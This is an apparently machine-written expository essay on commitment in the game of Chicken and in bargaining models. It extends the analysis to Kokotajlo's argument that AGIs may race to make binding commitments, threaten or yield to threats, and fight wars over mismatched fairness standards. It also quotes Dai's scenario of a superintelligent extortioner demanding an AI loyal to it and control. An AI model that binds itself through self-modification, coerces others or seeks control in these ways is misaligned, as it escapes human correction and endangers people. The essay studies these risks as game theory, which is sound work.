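# Commitment races in games of Chicken: why two agents who each expect the other to yield can crash

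## The game of Chicken and the choice between its two outcomes

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player would rather hold course while the other gives way, but the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. Game theorists use it to model standoffs, from two cars meeting at a single-lane bridge to two nuclear powers in a crisis. Biologists call it hawk–dove and apply it to animals contesting a territory. Much of the interest in the game comes from players' ability to bind themselves in advance. A player who visibly can no longer give way leaves the other little choice but to give way. Both players therefore have a reason to bind themselves early, but they collide if both do.

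The game is named after a dare like the one in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which teenagers drive stolen cars towards a cliff edge and the first to jump out is the "chicken". In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a version in which two fast cars head towards each other along a straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line in the middle, and whoever leaves the line first loses. Russell was campaigning for nuclear disarmament and used the game to portray "brinkmanship", the policy associated with the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles. People at the time also described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken. But the historian of war Lawrence Freedman (2017) points out in the *New Statesman* that President Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba largely by communicating with the Soviet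 leadership and proposing diplomatic solutions. The drivers in the basic game choose at the same moment and cannot communicate.

### Payoffs and best responses

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the following payoffs for the game. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the driver choosing the row, and the second is the payoff for the other driver.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
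|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a driver wants each outcome. Going straight against a driver who swerves is worth 1, swerving against a driver who goes straight is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. The order of the outcomes makes the game Chicken. Russell feared that players would sooner or later come to dread loss of face more than annihilation. In the table, swerving against a driver who goes straight would then be worth less than a crash. Going straight would be the better choice whatever the other driver did, and the game would no longer be Chicken. The crashes that concern theorists of commitment can happen even between drivers who always regard a crash as by far the worst outcome.

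A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of the other driver. If the other driver swerves, going straight gives 1 and swerving gives 0. If the other driver goes straight, doing the same gives −10 and swerving gives −1.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by switching alone. Two of the four cells are equilibria, the ones in which one driver swerves and the other does not. The crash is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better by swerving. Two swerves are not one either, because either driver could turn a 0 into a 1 by staying on the line. Freedman writes that game theorists predicted that both players would swerve, since humiliation is preferable to death. Swerving is the cautious choice, but a driver who is sure that the other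 will swerve does better by staying on the line.

### How sure a driver must be

Real drivers don't know what the other will do. Let p be the probability that a driver gives to the other's swerving. Going straight then brings 1 with probability p and −10 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10.

Swerving brings 0 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

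p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1.

Going straight is the better choice when 11p − 10 > p − 1, or p > 0.9, which means the driver must be more than 90% confident that the other will swerve. A driver who thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight should swerve, because the expected payoff is −0.5 for swerving and −4.5 for going straight.

The same threshold yields a third equilibrium, called the mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. A driver has reason to randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff, which happens exactly when p = 0.9. So if each driver swerves with probability 0.9, neither can gain by changing. Both swerve in 81% of games, exactly one swerves in 18%, and they crash in the remaining 1%. Each driver's expected payoff is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

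The mixed equilibrium is a poor result, because two drivers would average 0 and never crash if they took turns yielding or let one coin that both can see decide who yields (the shared coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium). In the mixed equilibrium, the drivers in effect toss separate coins, and occasionally both come up "straight". The 1% risk of a crash also adds up when the same drivers play repeatedly. After 69 games, the chance that they have crashed at least once is about one half.

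In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers do better on average when the crash is worse. If a crash loses each driver c points instead of 10 (with c greater than 1), the same steps give a threshold of 1 − 1/c, a crash probability of 1/c², and an expected payoff of −1/c for each driver. With c at 1,000, they crash once in a million games and each expects to lose only a thousandth of a point. This is reassuring only if the drivers are in the mixed equilibrium, which the payoffs in the table do not guarantee.

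### Two drivers who each expect the other to yield

Suppose two drivers approach each other and each is 95% sure that the other will yield. For each driver, going straight is worth 11 × 0.95 − 10 = 0.45, while swerving is worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so both go straight and crash.

It is hard to say what either driver did wrong. Each had consistent beliefs, saw a 5% risk of a crash, and correctly worked out that the risk was worth taking, so going straight was a best response to what each expected. They crashed because each expected the other to yield and neither did. Nothing in the game ensures that one driver's expectations match what the other will do.

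Game theorists often assume that players have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Even this may not be enough for each driver to work out what the other will do, so it may not rule out the beliefs that lead to a crash. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why with a gentler game, in which two friends want to meet at a party but cannot consult each other. Each gets 3 if both go to party A, 2 if both go to party B, and nothing if they miss each other. Going to B makes sense for a friend who is more than 60% confident that the other will be there. But the other will go to B only if he is more than 60% confident of meeting the first friend there, which depends on what he thinks the first friend believes about him, and so on. The friends can coherently both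 be confident about B at every level, or both be confident about A. If neither can reproduce the other's reasoning, they may each be confident about a different party and fail to meet.

The same regress appears in Chicken, except that each driver wants to do the opposite of what he expects the other to do. A driver goes straight only if he is more than 90% sure that the other will swerve. The other will swerve only if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the first driver will go straight. So the first driver needs to be confident that the other takes the threat seriously, which depends on how confident the other thinks the first driver is. Both drivers can reason this way and conclude that the other will yield.

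The drivers can't fall back on ignorance and give each option a probability of one half, because that assignment undermines itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point about the party game, and it also holds here. At one half, a driver should swerve. But the other driver is in the same position, so he should also start from one half and swerve. A driver who can follow that reasoning now has grounds for thinking that the other will almost certainly swerve, which is a reason to go straight.

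When a game has several equilibria, the problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which one the players will reach. In some games this hardly matters. For example, in a two-player game where the players' interests are exactly opposed, a given player gets the same payoff in all the equilibria, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. In Chicken, however, the two drivers rank the two pure equilibria in opposite orders, and if each plays their part in the one they prefer, they crash.

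In practice, people often solve the problem with something from outside the payoff table, such as a give-way sign at a narrow bridge. Repeated play can also help, because drivers who have met before have seen how each other behaves. Among animals, the owner of a territory usually fights and the intruder retreats. The opposite arrangement would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant does leave when an intruder appears. Drivers can also base their expectations on experience of the whole population. If fewer than one driver in ten goes straight, going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving, so more drivers do it and the share drifts back towards one in ten. But two strangers who meet once, with no sign and no history to guide them, can only guess what the other will do.

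### The steering wheel

One way out is for a driver to remove the other's uncertainty. Suppose one driver will go straight no matter what, and the other knows it. The other's p is now 0, so going straight is worth −10 and swerving −1, and the other swerves. The stubborn driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, games of this kind seem to favour people who do not weigh consequences at all.

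A driver can gain an advantage by removing their own ability to swerve. The standard example is a driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. This is a commitment, a step that removes or penalises an agent's later options so that the agent will act in a fixed way. The chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, from a set of online notes on behavioural economics, lists two conditions for a commitment to work. The other player must be able to observe it, and the player who makes it must be unable to reverse it. When both conditions hold, Chicken changes from a game of simultaneous choices into one with two stages. The first driver throws away the wheel, then the other sees this and responds, which resolves the selection problem in the first driver's favour.

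In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) explained the logic of commitment using the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but simply saying so would not convince the seller. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

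Schelling noted two ways the bet can fail. A seller who can reach the third party might pay a modest sum to have the bet called off, which would release the buyer from his commitment. And if the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. In a footnote, Schelling applies the argument to driving. He suggests that the right of way might go to the first driver to take out full and visible insurance against every kind of accident, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid one. In the table, the insurance raises the driver's payoff from a crash from −10 to about 0, so going straight is better than swerving whatever the other driver does. The other driver cannot do the same, because no company will now sell him a policy.

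Discarding the steering wheel is a tactic from the Cold War version of the game. Freedman mentions it and feigned drunkenness as ways in which a player could rationally choose to appear irrational. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, likened international crises to Chicken in his book *On Escalation* (1965). He thought that a side desperate to settle without any risk would probably get a very bad bargain, which is a reason to look immovable. But he also saw the danger of both sides doing this. A July 1965 review in The New York Review of Books picked out a passage in which he warns that states that keep playing may well end up at war, and that their governments may find out too late that two sides cannot both hold to conflicting demands.

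Kahn called the wider family of tactics the "rationality of irrationality", meaning cases in which people can gain a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or from the mere expectation of it (Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). It is much less clear whether the tactic works outside the game. In 1969 President Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism and beyond restraint when angry. There is some evidence that the United States raised its nuclear alert level to reinforce this message. According to Freedman, there is no evidence that this had much effect on the government in Hanoi. He sees a dilemma in the "madman" strategy generally, because madness that a leader can switch on and off is not credible, while real madness is dangerous. Throwing away a steering wheel avoids the credibility problem because anyone can see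 that it is missing, but political leaders rarely have such a convenient way to commit themselves.

Schelling had also seen that two bargainers can commit themselves to incompatible positions without knowing it. If they make binding offers by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives.

### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Philosophers disagree about what it means to choose well, and three of their answers matter a good deal for how Chicken turns out.

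Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Two drivers who decide at the same moment cannot influence each other's decisions, so a causal reasoner uses the same p to value going straight and swerving. The threshold of 0.9 depends on using the same p for both acts.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. A driver who believes that the other thinks in much the same way may treat a decision to go straight as a sign that the other will go straight too, which makes p lower for going straight than for swerving. In the party game, if each friend can reproduce the other's reasoning, choosing party A is good evidence that both will be there, which is worth 3, and choosing B is good evidence of a meeting worth 2. An evidential reasoner therefore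 goes to A and can ignore the regress.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its prior, the probabilities it assigned before learning anything about the particular agent it faces, and keeps to that policy even after learning more. A causal or evidential reasoner who sees the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window will normally swerve, since −1 is better than −10. An updateless driver may still go straight if never yielding to such tricks looked, in advance, like the best policy for discouraging them. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

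## The case that racing to commit ends in a crash

Throwing away the steering wheel works equally well for either driver, so each has a reason to do it before the other can. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that the same incentive could lead capable agents to make binding commitments before they understand them. He calls this a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The logic applies to agents of any kind, but his main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because a program that can rewrite its own code may be able to bind itself more firmly than people can.

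### Agents that both threaten and give in

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do. Such an agent chooses its actions entirely by their expected consequences and does not care how its present options came about. If a robber has arranged matters so that handing over a wallet has better consequences than refusing, a consequentialist hands it over, even though the robber created the choice on purpose. Kokotajlo admits that the definition is fuzzy. He narrows the word because, on a loose enough reading, even obeying the moral law could count as a consequence, which would make everyone a consequentialist.

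An agent like this will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, because yielding then has better consequences than resisting. Kokotajlo calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards". In Chicken, the bully throws out the steering wheel, and the coward sees this and swerves. The same agent could play either part, depending on which driver commits first. This also holds for extortion and for dividing a pie. A likely victim can win the race too if, before anyone makes a threat, it commits never to give in.

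In ordinary life, reputation restrains both habits. A child who hands over lunch money once may expect to lose it every day, so even a thorough consequentialist might refuse. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint fails when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, or when reputation matters little. He adds that the first to commit may keep the advantage even when the agents meet repeatedly, and appeals to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, these results show that if the players are patient, almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish departures from it. If both players initially expect player 1 to punish any departure from player 1's favourite arrangement, player 2 does best to go along with it. An early commitment by player 1 could create that expectation. Kokotajlo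 later said that he meant this as an intuition and that the theorem does not prove his point.

### Committing before thinking enough

An agent can commit "first" even if it acts later by the clock. Each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and a consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. The order that matters, known as logical time, depends on which agent's reasoning takes the other's commitment into account. Suppose agent B studies agent A's design and predicts that A will demand four-fifths of a pie and fight if it gets less. If B treats that demand as fixed and settles for one-fifth, A has moved first in logical time, even if A has not yet made the demand or started running.

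In this example B loses because it knows more. An ignorant agent that commits to its favourite plan can beat a well-informed one if the well-informed agent foresees the commitment and yields to it. Thinking longer before committing makes a foolish commitment less likely, but it may also reveal the other agent's commitment, and a consequentialist can then only adapt to it.

Both agents would do better if both thought for longer, yet each gains by committing slightly before the other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns at either taking the larger part of a growing pot or leaving it for the other. Both profit if the pot grows, but each wants to take it one turn before the other. Game theorists usually reason backwards from the last turn and conclude that the first player should take the pot immediately. Kokotajlo's conclusion is milder. He expects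 agents to balance the pull to commit against the wish to learn more, and to commit much sooner than would be best for them collectively.

He thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents who have no contact bargain by reasoning about what the other would do. Each agent responds directly to the other's thoughts, so neither can bluff or hide that it is taking longer to think. He presents this as his own reading of a problem that others had already described.

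In the cases so far, the race produces a winner and a loser. It ends in a crash if both agents commit before either learns that the other has, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Each would have swerved if he had seen the other's wheel go first. On a real road, a driver who had merely expected the other to yield might notice his mistake and swerve late, but a driver who has thrown out his wheel can no longer swerve.

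### Two standards of fairness

Agents can also collide when neither is trying to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory and commitment races, and each then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

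Both solutions are formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, measured against what each party would get without one. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When two people who value money equally divide a sum, both formulas recommend an equal split. They can recommend different agreements when the available options are lopsided.

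Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a small example shows how the clash works. Suppose that agent 2 can get 10 as long as agent 1 gets no more than 5. Beyond that point, each extra unit for agent 1 costs agent 2 two units. If u1 and u2 are the two payoffs, the most that agent 2 can get is

u2 = 10 when u1 is at most 5, and u2 = 20 − 2u1 when u1 is between 5 and 10.

If they fight, each gets 0. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. On the flat part, the product rises until u1 = 5. On the sloping part, it is u1 × (20 − 2u1), which is greatest at u1 = 5. The Nash solution is therefore (5, 10), with a product of 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 10 for both, so their payoffs are equal. Setting u = 20 − 2u gives u = 20/3, or about 6.67 each.

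| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| What each agent insists on | 6.67 | 10 |
| War | 0 | 0 |

Suppose agent 1 has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and agent 2 to the Nash standard. Agent 1 insists on 6.67, which leaves at most 6.67 for agent 2. Agent 2 insists on 10, which leaves at most 5 for agent 1. No agreement satisfies both, so they fight and get nothing, although each would have been better off accepting the other's standard.

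Neither standard is obviously unreasonable, so two careful thinkers could choose differently. Both formulas would recommend (5, 10) if no agreement gave agent 1 more than 5. The agents disagree only about whether having such agreements available entitles agent 1 to a larger share.

Agents with different standards do not always fight. If agent 1 had adopted the Nash standard and agent 2 the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, agent 1 would have insisted on 5 and agent 2 on 6.67, and they could have met both demands with something to spare. They fight only when each has adopted the standard that favours itself. But an agent that expects others to adapt to its commitments has a reason to choose that standard.

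Human bargainers have similar trouble. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in which pairs of people bargained by computer over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. One fair division is 50 tickets each. Another gives 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize and 20 to the other, so that each has expected winnings of $4. When people knew only their own prize, almost all pairs agreed on 50 each. When both knew both prizes, the agreements varied much more and averaged about halfway between the two divisions.

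Across three such experiments, between 8% and 33% of bargains ended in disagreement, which left both people with nothing. Disagreement was most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it was not public knowledge who knew what. The participants could exchange messages and change their offers until the deadline, whereas the agents in Kokotajlo's example settled on their standards years before they met.

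### The objections Kokotajlo anticipated

Kokotajlo argues that an AGI might fail to choose a better commitment even when a human reader can see the disaster coming. The race pushes agents to commit early, when they may not yet be as wise as people in every way that matters. Even agents wiser than people could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. A reader of his post suggested committing to resist bullying while leaving room to admit that one's definition of bullying was wrong. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but thought that it might have undiscovered flaws and that an AI would not necessarily adopt it.

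Another objection is that threats, surrender and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so there is little reason to expect them among AGIs. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by changing its code, whereas people can seldom bind themselves for life at will. He also thinks that AGIs could make their threats more credible, that some would be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain them less. For example, an AGI may not believe that other powerful agents around it would bully it if it showed weakness. Finally, he points out that brutal threats and costly fights do occur among people, especially under anarchy, and that AGIs ought to do better than people.

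The replies about commitment and credibility work only if one program can read and trust another's commitments. That may be hard, because a program's code may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour, just as a driver who throws out a steering wheel could have a spare that the other driver can't see.

The last objection in the post is that an agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also be persuaded by many other arguments of the form "do this now, before it's too late", and would be too gullible to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection looks weak, because committing early makes sense for each agent if the other will see the commitment and yield. A discerning agent could reject all the silly appeals to urgency and still accept this argument.

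Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. He argues that they are worth studying because so much could be at stake.

### Bargainers who gamble on commitment

Economists had asked decades earlier whether rational bargainers would bind themselves to incompatible demands. The players in their models understand the game perfectly, so the models are directly relevant to the objection about foolishness.

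Vincent Crawford built the first formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates it, changing only what the players get if both back down. Two players bargain over a pie of size 1 and announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they asked for plus half of anything left over. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. If both accept, each gets the other's offer and they share the rest equally.

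Backing down can carry a penalty, as when a politician breaks a public promise and loses votes. When the players make their demands, they do not yet know how large their penalties would be. With probability q, a player's penalty is greater than the value of the whole pie, so the player will certainly stick. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The two penalties are independent, and each player learns only their own before choosing whether to stick.

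Suppose q is 0.4 and the players are about to demand half each. One of them considers demanding 0.75 instead. There are four possibilities:

- With probability 0.36, both can back down freely. Both do, and she gets 0.625.
- With probability 0.24, only she has the high cost. He backs down, and she gets 0.75.
- With probability 0.24, only he has the high cost. She backs down and gets 0.5.
- With probability 0.16, both have the high cost, and she gets nothing.

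On average she gets 0.525, more than the 0.5 from an even split, so she is better off gambling. The other player has the same incentive. In one equilibrium, each player demands (1 + q)/2, which is 0.7 here. They reach an impasse with probability q², or 16%, and each can expect 0.42. Both would prefer an even split, but neither can get one by demanding less, because the other is offering only 0.3.

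Dutta proves that for every q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of impasse is q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Impasse is therefore hardest to rule out when commitments are unreliable, because each player can hope that its own commitment will hold and the other's will not.

In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found that clashes could be much more likely than this. They assume that the size of the pie and the rationality of both negotiators are common knowledge, and that each negotiator can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In each of the two equilibria where neither negotiator randomises, one party takes everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the negotiators disagree with high probability.

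A short calculation shows why. Call the cost of committing c, and suppose the negotiators split the pie evenly if neither commits. A negotiator who commits to taking everything gets 1 − c if the other is flexible and −c if the other has made the same commitment. A flexible negotiator gets 0.5 against another flexible one, and nothing against a committed one. If each commits with probability m, the two options are equally good when

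(1 − m) − c = (1 − m)/2, or m = 1 − 2c.

If committing costs 1% of the pie, each negotiator commits 98% of the time and they clash about 96% of the time. Each can expect only 1% of the pie, although they could have split it equally. Yielding to someone who has claimed the whole pie is worth no more than an impasse, so the cost of committing is the only reason not to commit, and lowering it makes a clash even more likely.

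In a 2008 paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen also allowed commitment attempts to fail. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q, and a negotiator whose attempt fails can still yield. If q is 0.9 and an attempt costs 0.01, a negotiator's expected payoffs from trying to claim the whole pie and from staying flexible are as follows.

| | Other attempts to commit | Other stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
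| Attempt to commit | 0.085 | 0.94 |
| Stay flexible | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Each negotiator does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does, so both attempt, and both attempts succeed 81% of the time. Neither has misjudged the other. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that when attempts can fail and reduce a player's payoff only slightly, both players attempting to commit is the only outcome left after they repeatedly rule out strategies that are always worse than some alternative.

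The result depends on an impasse being no worse than total surrender, but in Chicken it is worse. In the earlier example, the payoff is −10 for a crash and −1 for swerving alone. Suppose that trying to commit is free, that each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, that drivers whose attempts fail can still respond to the other, and that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If both drivers attempt to commit, each has an expected payoff of −10q². A driver who stays flexible while the other attempts has an expected payoff of −q, so attempting is the better reply only if q is below 0.1. If q is above 0.1, each driver wants to commit only if the other does not, which makes the choice to commit another game of Chicken. The risk of a terrible crash gives rational drivers a reason to hold back, but it does not settle which of them should.

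Clashes can also disappear when a player's power to commit depends on both players' demands. Dutta considers two players who face the same penalty for backing down, which can take any value in a range and which both learn almost exactly after making their demands. The player who demanded less has left more for the other, so the player who demanded more gains more by backing down and is the one who does. Each player therefore wants to make the smaller of two incompatible demands, and Dutta shows that impasse never occurs if they choose their demands without randomising. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately when their demands determine how strongly they can commit.

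Commitments that wear off do less damage too. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assume that commitments lapse at random and that uncommitted negotiators can make new ones. The negotiators start with incompatible demands and agree once one of the commitments lapses, so the result is a delay rather than a permanent impasse. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

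Adding parties can make matters worse. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study groups of three or more in which everyone must consent. There is always an equilibrium in which all members make the most aggressive commitments and agreement is delayed, and the delay worsens as the group grows. If a proposal can pass with one member opposed, the delay disappears, because proposers can leave out whoever demands the most.

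These models are a good answer to the claim that only fools would clash, but Kokotajlo is worried about a different kind of failure. Crawford's players take a calculated risk that their demands will collide, whereas the two AGIs with different standards of fairness did not foresee the collision. The players in Crawford's model and in Ellingsen and Miettinen's also commit at a fixed stage and have unlimited reasoning ability, so these models don't support the claim that agents will cut their thinking short to commit first.

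### Whether agents would stay in the race

Kokotajlo himself came to doubt that agents would remain consequentialists in his narrow sense. An agent that understands commitment races can see that being known to give in invites threats, so it has a reason to become a different kind of agent. He calls consequentialism a "repulsor state", one that agents tend to leave. He also expects most realistic agents, biological or artificial, to start out with some evolved or learned defences against exploitation. Human anger is arguably one of these, since someone who seeks revenge for a murdered relative is in a sense keeping a commitment they were born with.

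If many agents have such defences, bullying has a lower expected payoff. In Chicken, if one driver in ten refuses to yield to an opponent who visibly throws out the steering wheel, throwing it out has an expected payoff of −0.1, worse than the 0 each driver gets when both swerve. But defences can also cause crashes. The two AGIs in the fairness example had already stopped giving in to bullies, and they went to war because their defences did not match.

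Kokotajlo thinks AGIs as competent as people in these matters would most likely talk things over, fight occasionally and eventually create a stable government. He still considers the risk unacceptably high. Developers might build narrow consequentialists, knowingly or not, because the standard theories of rational choice that experts would recommend are consequentialist in his sense.

Wei Dai, who devised early versions of updateless decision theory, doubts that AGIs that learn from people or defer to them would handle threats better than people do, since people and governments often give in. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai replied that today's exploiters must keep their victims alive and fairly content to profit from them, whereas a superintelligent one could demand that its victims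 build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

Dai also sees the race as a fundamental challenge to decision theory, not just a matter of getting AGIs to follow a solution that theorists already roughly know. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said how he would respond to an unfair demand in one game, but Dai does not know how to turn that response into a general theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought others had got stuck at about the same place. Dai considers it plausible that no neat solution exists, and that agents will simply try to win the race as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with trade and cooperation.

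## Blindfolds and scanners: the reply that an unseen commitment has no force

In Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen. A reader commenting on *The Commitment Races problem* used this point to object to Kokotajlo's whole argument. The reader argued that a commitment is useless unless its maker can credibly communicate it, and that the other side can refuse to receive the message. A driver in Chicken, for example, can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing the other driver throw away the wheel.

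Suppose a blindfolded driver will swerve with probability s, which depends only on what she believed before the game. If the other driver throws out his wheel, his expected payoff is 11s − 10. If he keeps the wheel, he gets the same expected payoff by driving straight and s − 1 by swerving. Throwing out the wheel therefore never gains him anything, and it hurts him whenever s is below 0.9. At s = 0.5, he expects −4.5 without the wheel but could expect −0.5 by keeping it and swerving. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

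The commenter drew the same conclusion about updateless agents. An agent has no strategic reason to make itself updateless unless it expects others to notice the change, and the others can commit to not noticing.

A blindfold has an obvious cost, which is that the driver can't see whether the other car has swerved. The commenter's remedy is a scanner, a laser device that beeps if the other car turns aside. It tells the driver what the other has done and nothing about what he has bound himself to do. To see what it is worth, suppose the other driver swerves in good time with probability p, whatever she does. She goes straight if she hears the beep, and swerves at the last safe moment if she doesn't. Her expected payoff is

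p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.95 this is 0.9, compared with 0.45 for driving straight without a scanner. At p = 0.5 it is 0, compared with −0.5 for swerving. The commenter argued that if both drivers carry scanners, they are playing the original game of Chicken again, except that neither has any reason to remove the steering wheel. They might still crash, but they would no longer race to commit.

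### Whether a scanner is a weakness

Kokotajlo replied that the problem of communication largely disappears in acausal bargaining, where the agents reason about each other directly. He agreed that ordinary encounters are messier, but thought agents could still race in them. He asked why a driver should prefer a blindfold and scanner to a blindfold alone, when the driver with the scanner loses to the driver without one.

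He had in mind a blindfolded driver who holds his course and cannot find out what the other driver does. The driver with the scanner waits for a beep that never comes, so she has to swerve and the blindfolded driver wins. Which equipment is better depends on what each driver expects the other to bring. If each thinks the other will probably bring a scanner, both may come without one and crash. Kokotajlo added that this is especially likely if they don't regard their choices as strongly correlated, or if they reason causally.

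The commenter answered that the driver with the scanner does not necessarily lose. A blindfolded driver can still swerve, and will do so if their prior makes a crash look likely. The driver with the scanner then hears the beep, goes straight and wins. The scanner's extra information may help its owner avoid a crash. Going without a scanner brings no advantage unless the other driver knows about it, and then the drivers are communicating again.

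Who is right depends on whether the drivers can see each other's equipment. If they can't, the commenter is right. A driver with a hidden scanner can do everything a driver without one can, including ignoring the beep, so having it can only help. If the equipment is visible, Kokotajlo is right, because a driver who visibly cannot react has committed himself in much the same way as if he had thrown out the wheel. The other driver knows that she can't influence what he does, and if she expects him to go straight, she has to yield.

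*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates this difference with a numerical example of two firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms choose at the same time, each earns 6. If one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces more and earns 7, while the follower produces less and earns 2, which is 4 less than it would earn if it couldn't see the leader's choice.

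They then let chance decide whether the follower can see, and only the follower learns the result. When the probability of seeing is between two-thirds and three-quarters, the leader randomises. A follower who can see then earns about 3.33 on average, and one who can't earns about 2.67. The information is now worth having because the leader no longer knows that the follower has it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit Neyman (1991) with the underlying point that the follower suffers in the open version because her rival knows she is better informed.

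### The game of choosing equipment

The visible case is itself a game. Suppose each driver decides before setting off whether to mount a scanner on the car. A driver with a scanner is responsive. She can see whether the other car has one, and she adjusts to what the other driver does. A driver without a scanner is unresponsive, so he ignores the other car's equipment and acts on his prior, which leads him to go straight.

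If both drivers are responsive, they play ordinary Chicken, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. If only one is responsive, that driver yields, and if neither is, they crash.

| | Other is responsive | Other is unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| Unresponsive | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken again, with almost the same numbers. Let r be the probability that the other driver is responsive. Leaving the scanner at home is worth 11r − 10, and taking it is worth 0.9r − 1. The driver does better without it when

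11r − 10 > 0.9r − 1, or r > 0.891.

The driver therefore has to be a little over 89% confident that the other will bring a scanner before going without one is the better choice. If each driver is 95% confident, going without is worth 0.45 and taking the scanner is worth about −0.15. Both leave their scanners behind, and they crash for the same reason as the two drivers who each expected the other to swerve.

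Even without mistaken expectations, the choice of whether to bring a scanner leaves both drivers worse off. In the mixed equilibrium of the equipment game, each driver brings a scanner with probability 0.891. In about 1.2% of games, neither driver brings one and they crash. In another 0.8%, both bring scanners and then crash while playing ordinary Chicken. The total risk is about 2%, twice the risk in ordinary Chicken alone, and each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

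A defender of the blindfold could reply that a driver should also refuse to find out whether the other car has a scanner. But if that refusal is visible, it is another way to be unresponsive, and it adds another game of the same form on top of the last. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each driver expects a payoff of about −0.29. With ten such choices in all, counting the driving itself, the expected payoff is about −0.76. As more choices are added, it approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by yielding to someone who goes straight.

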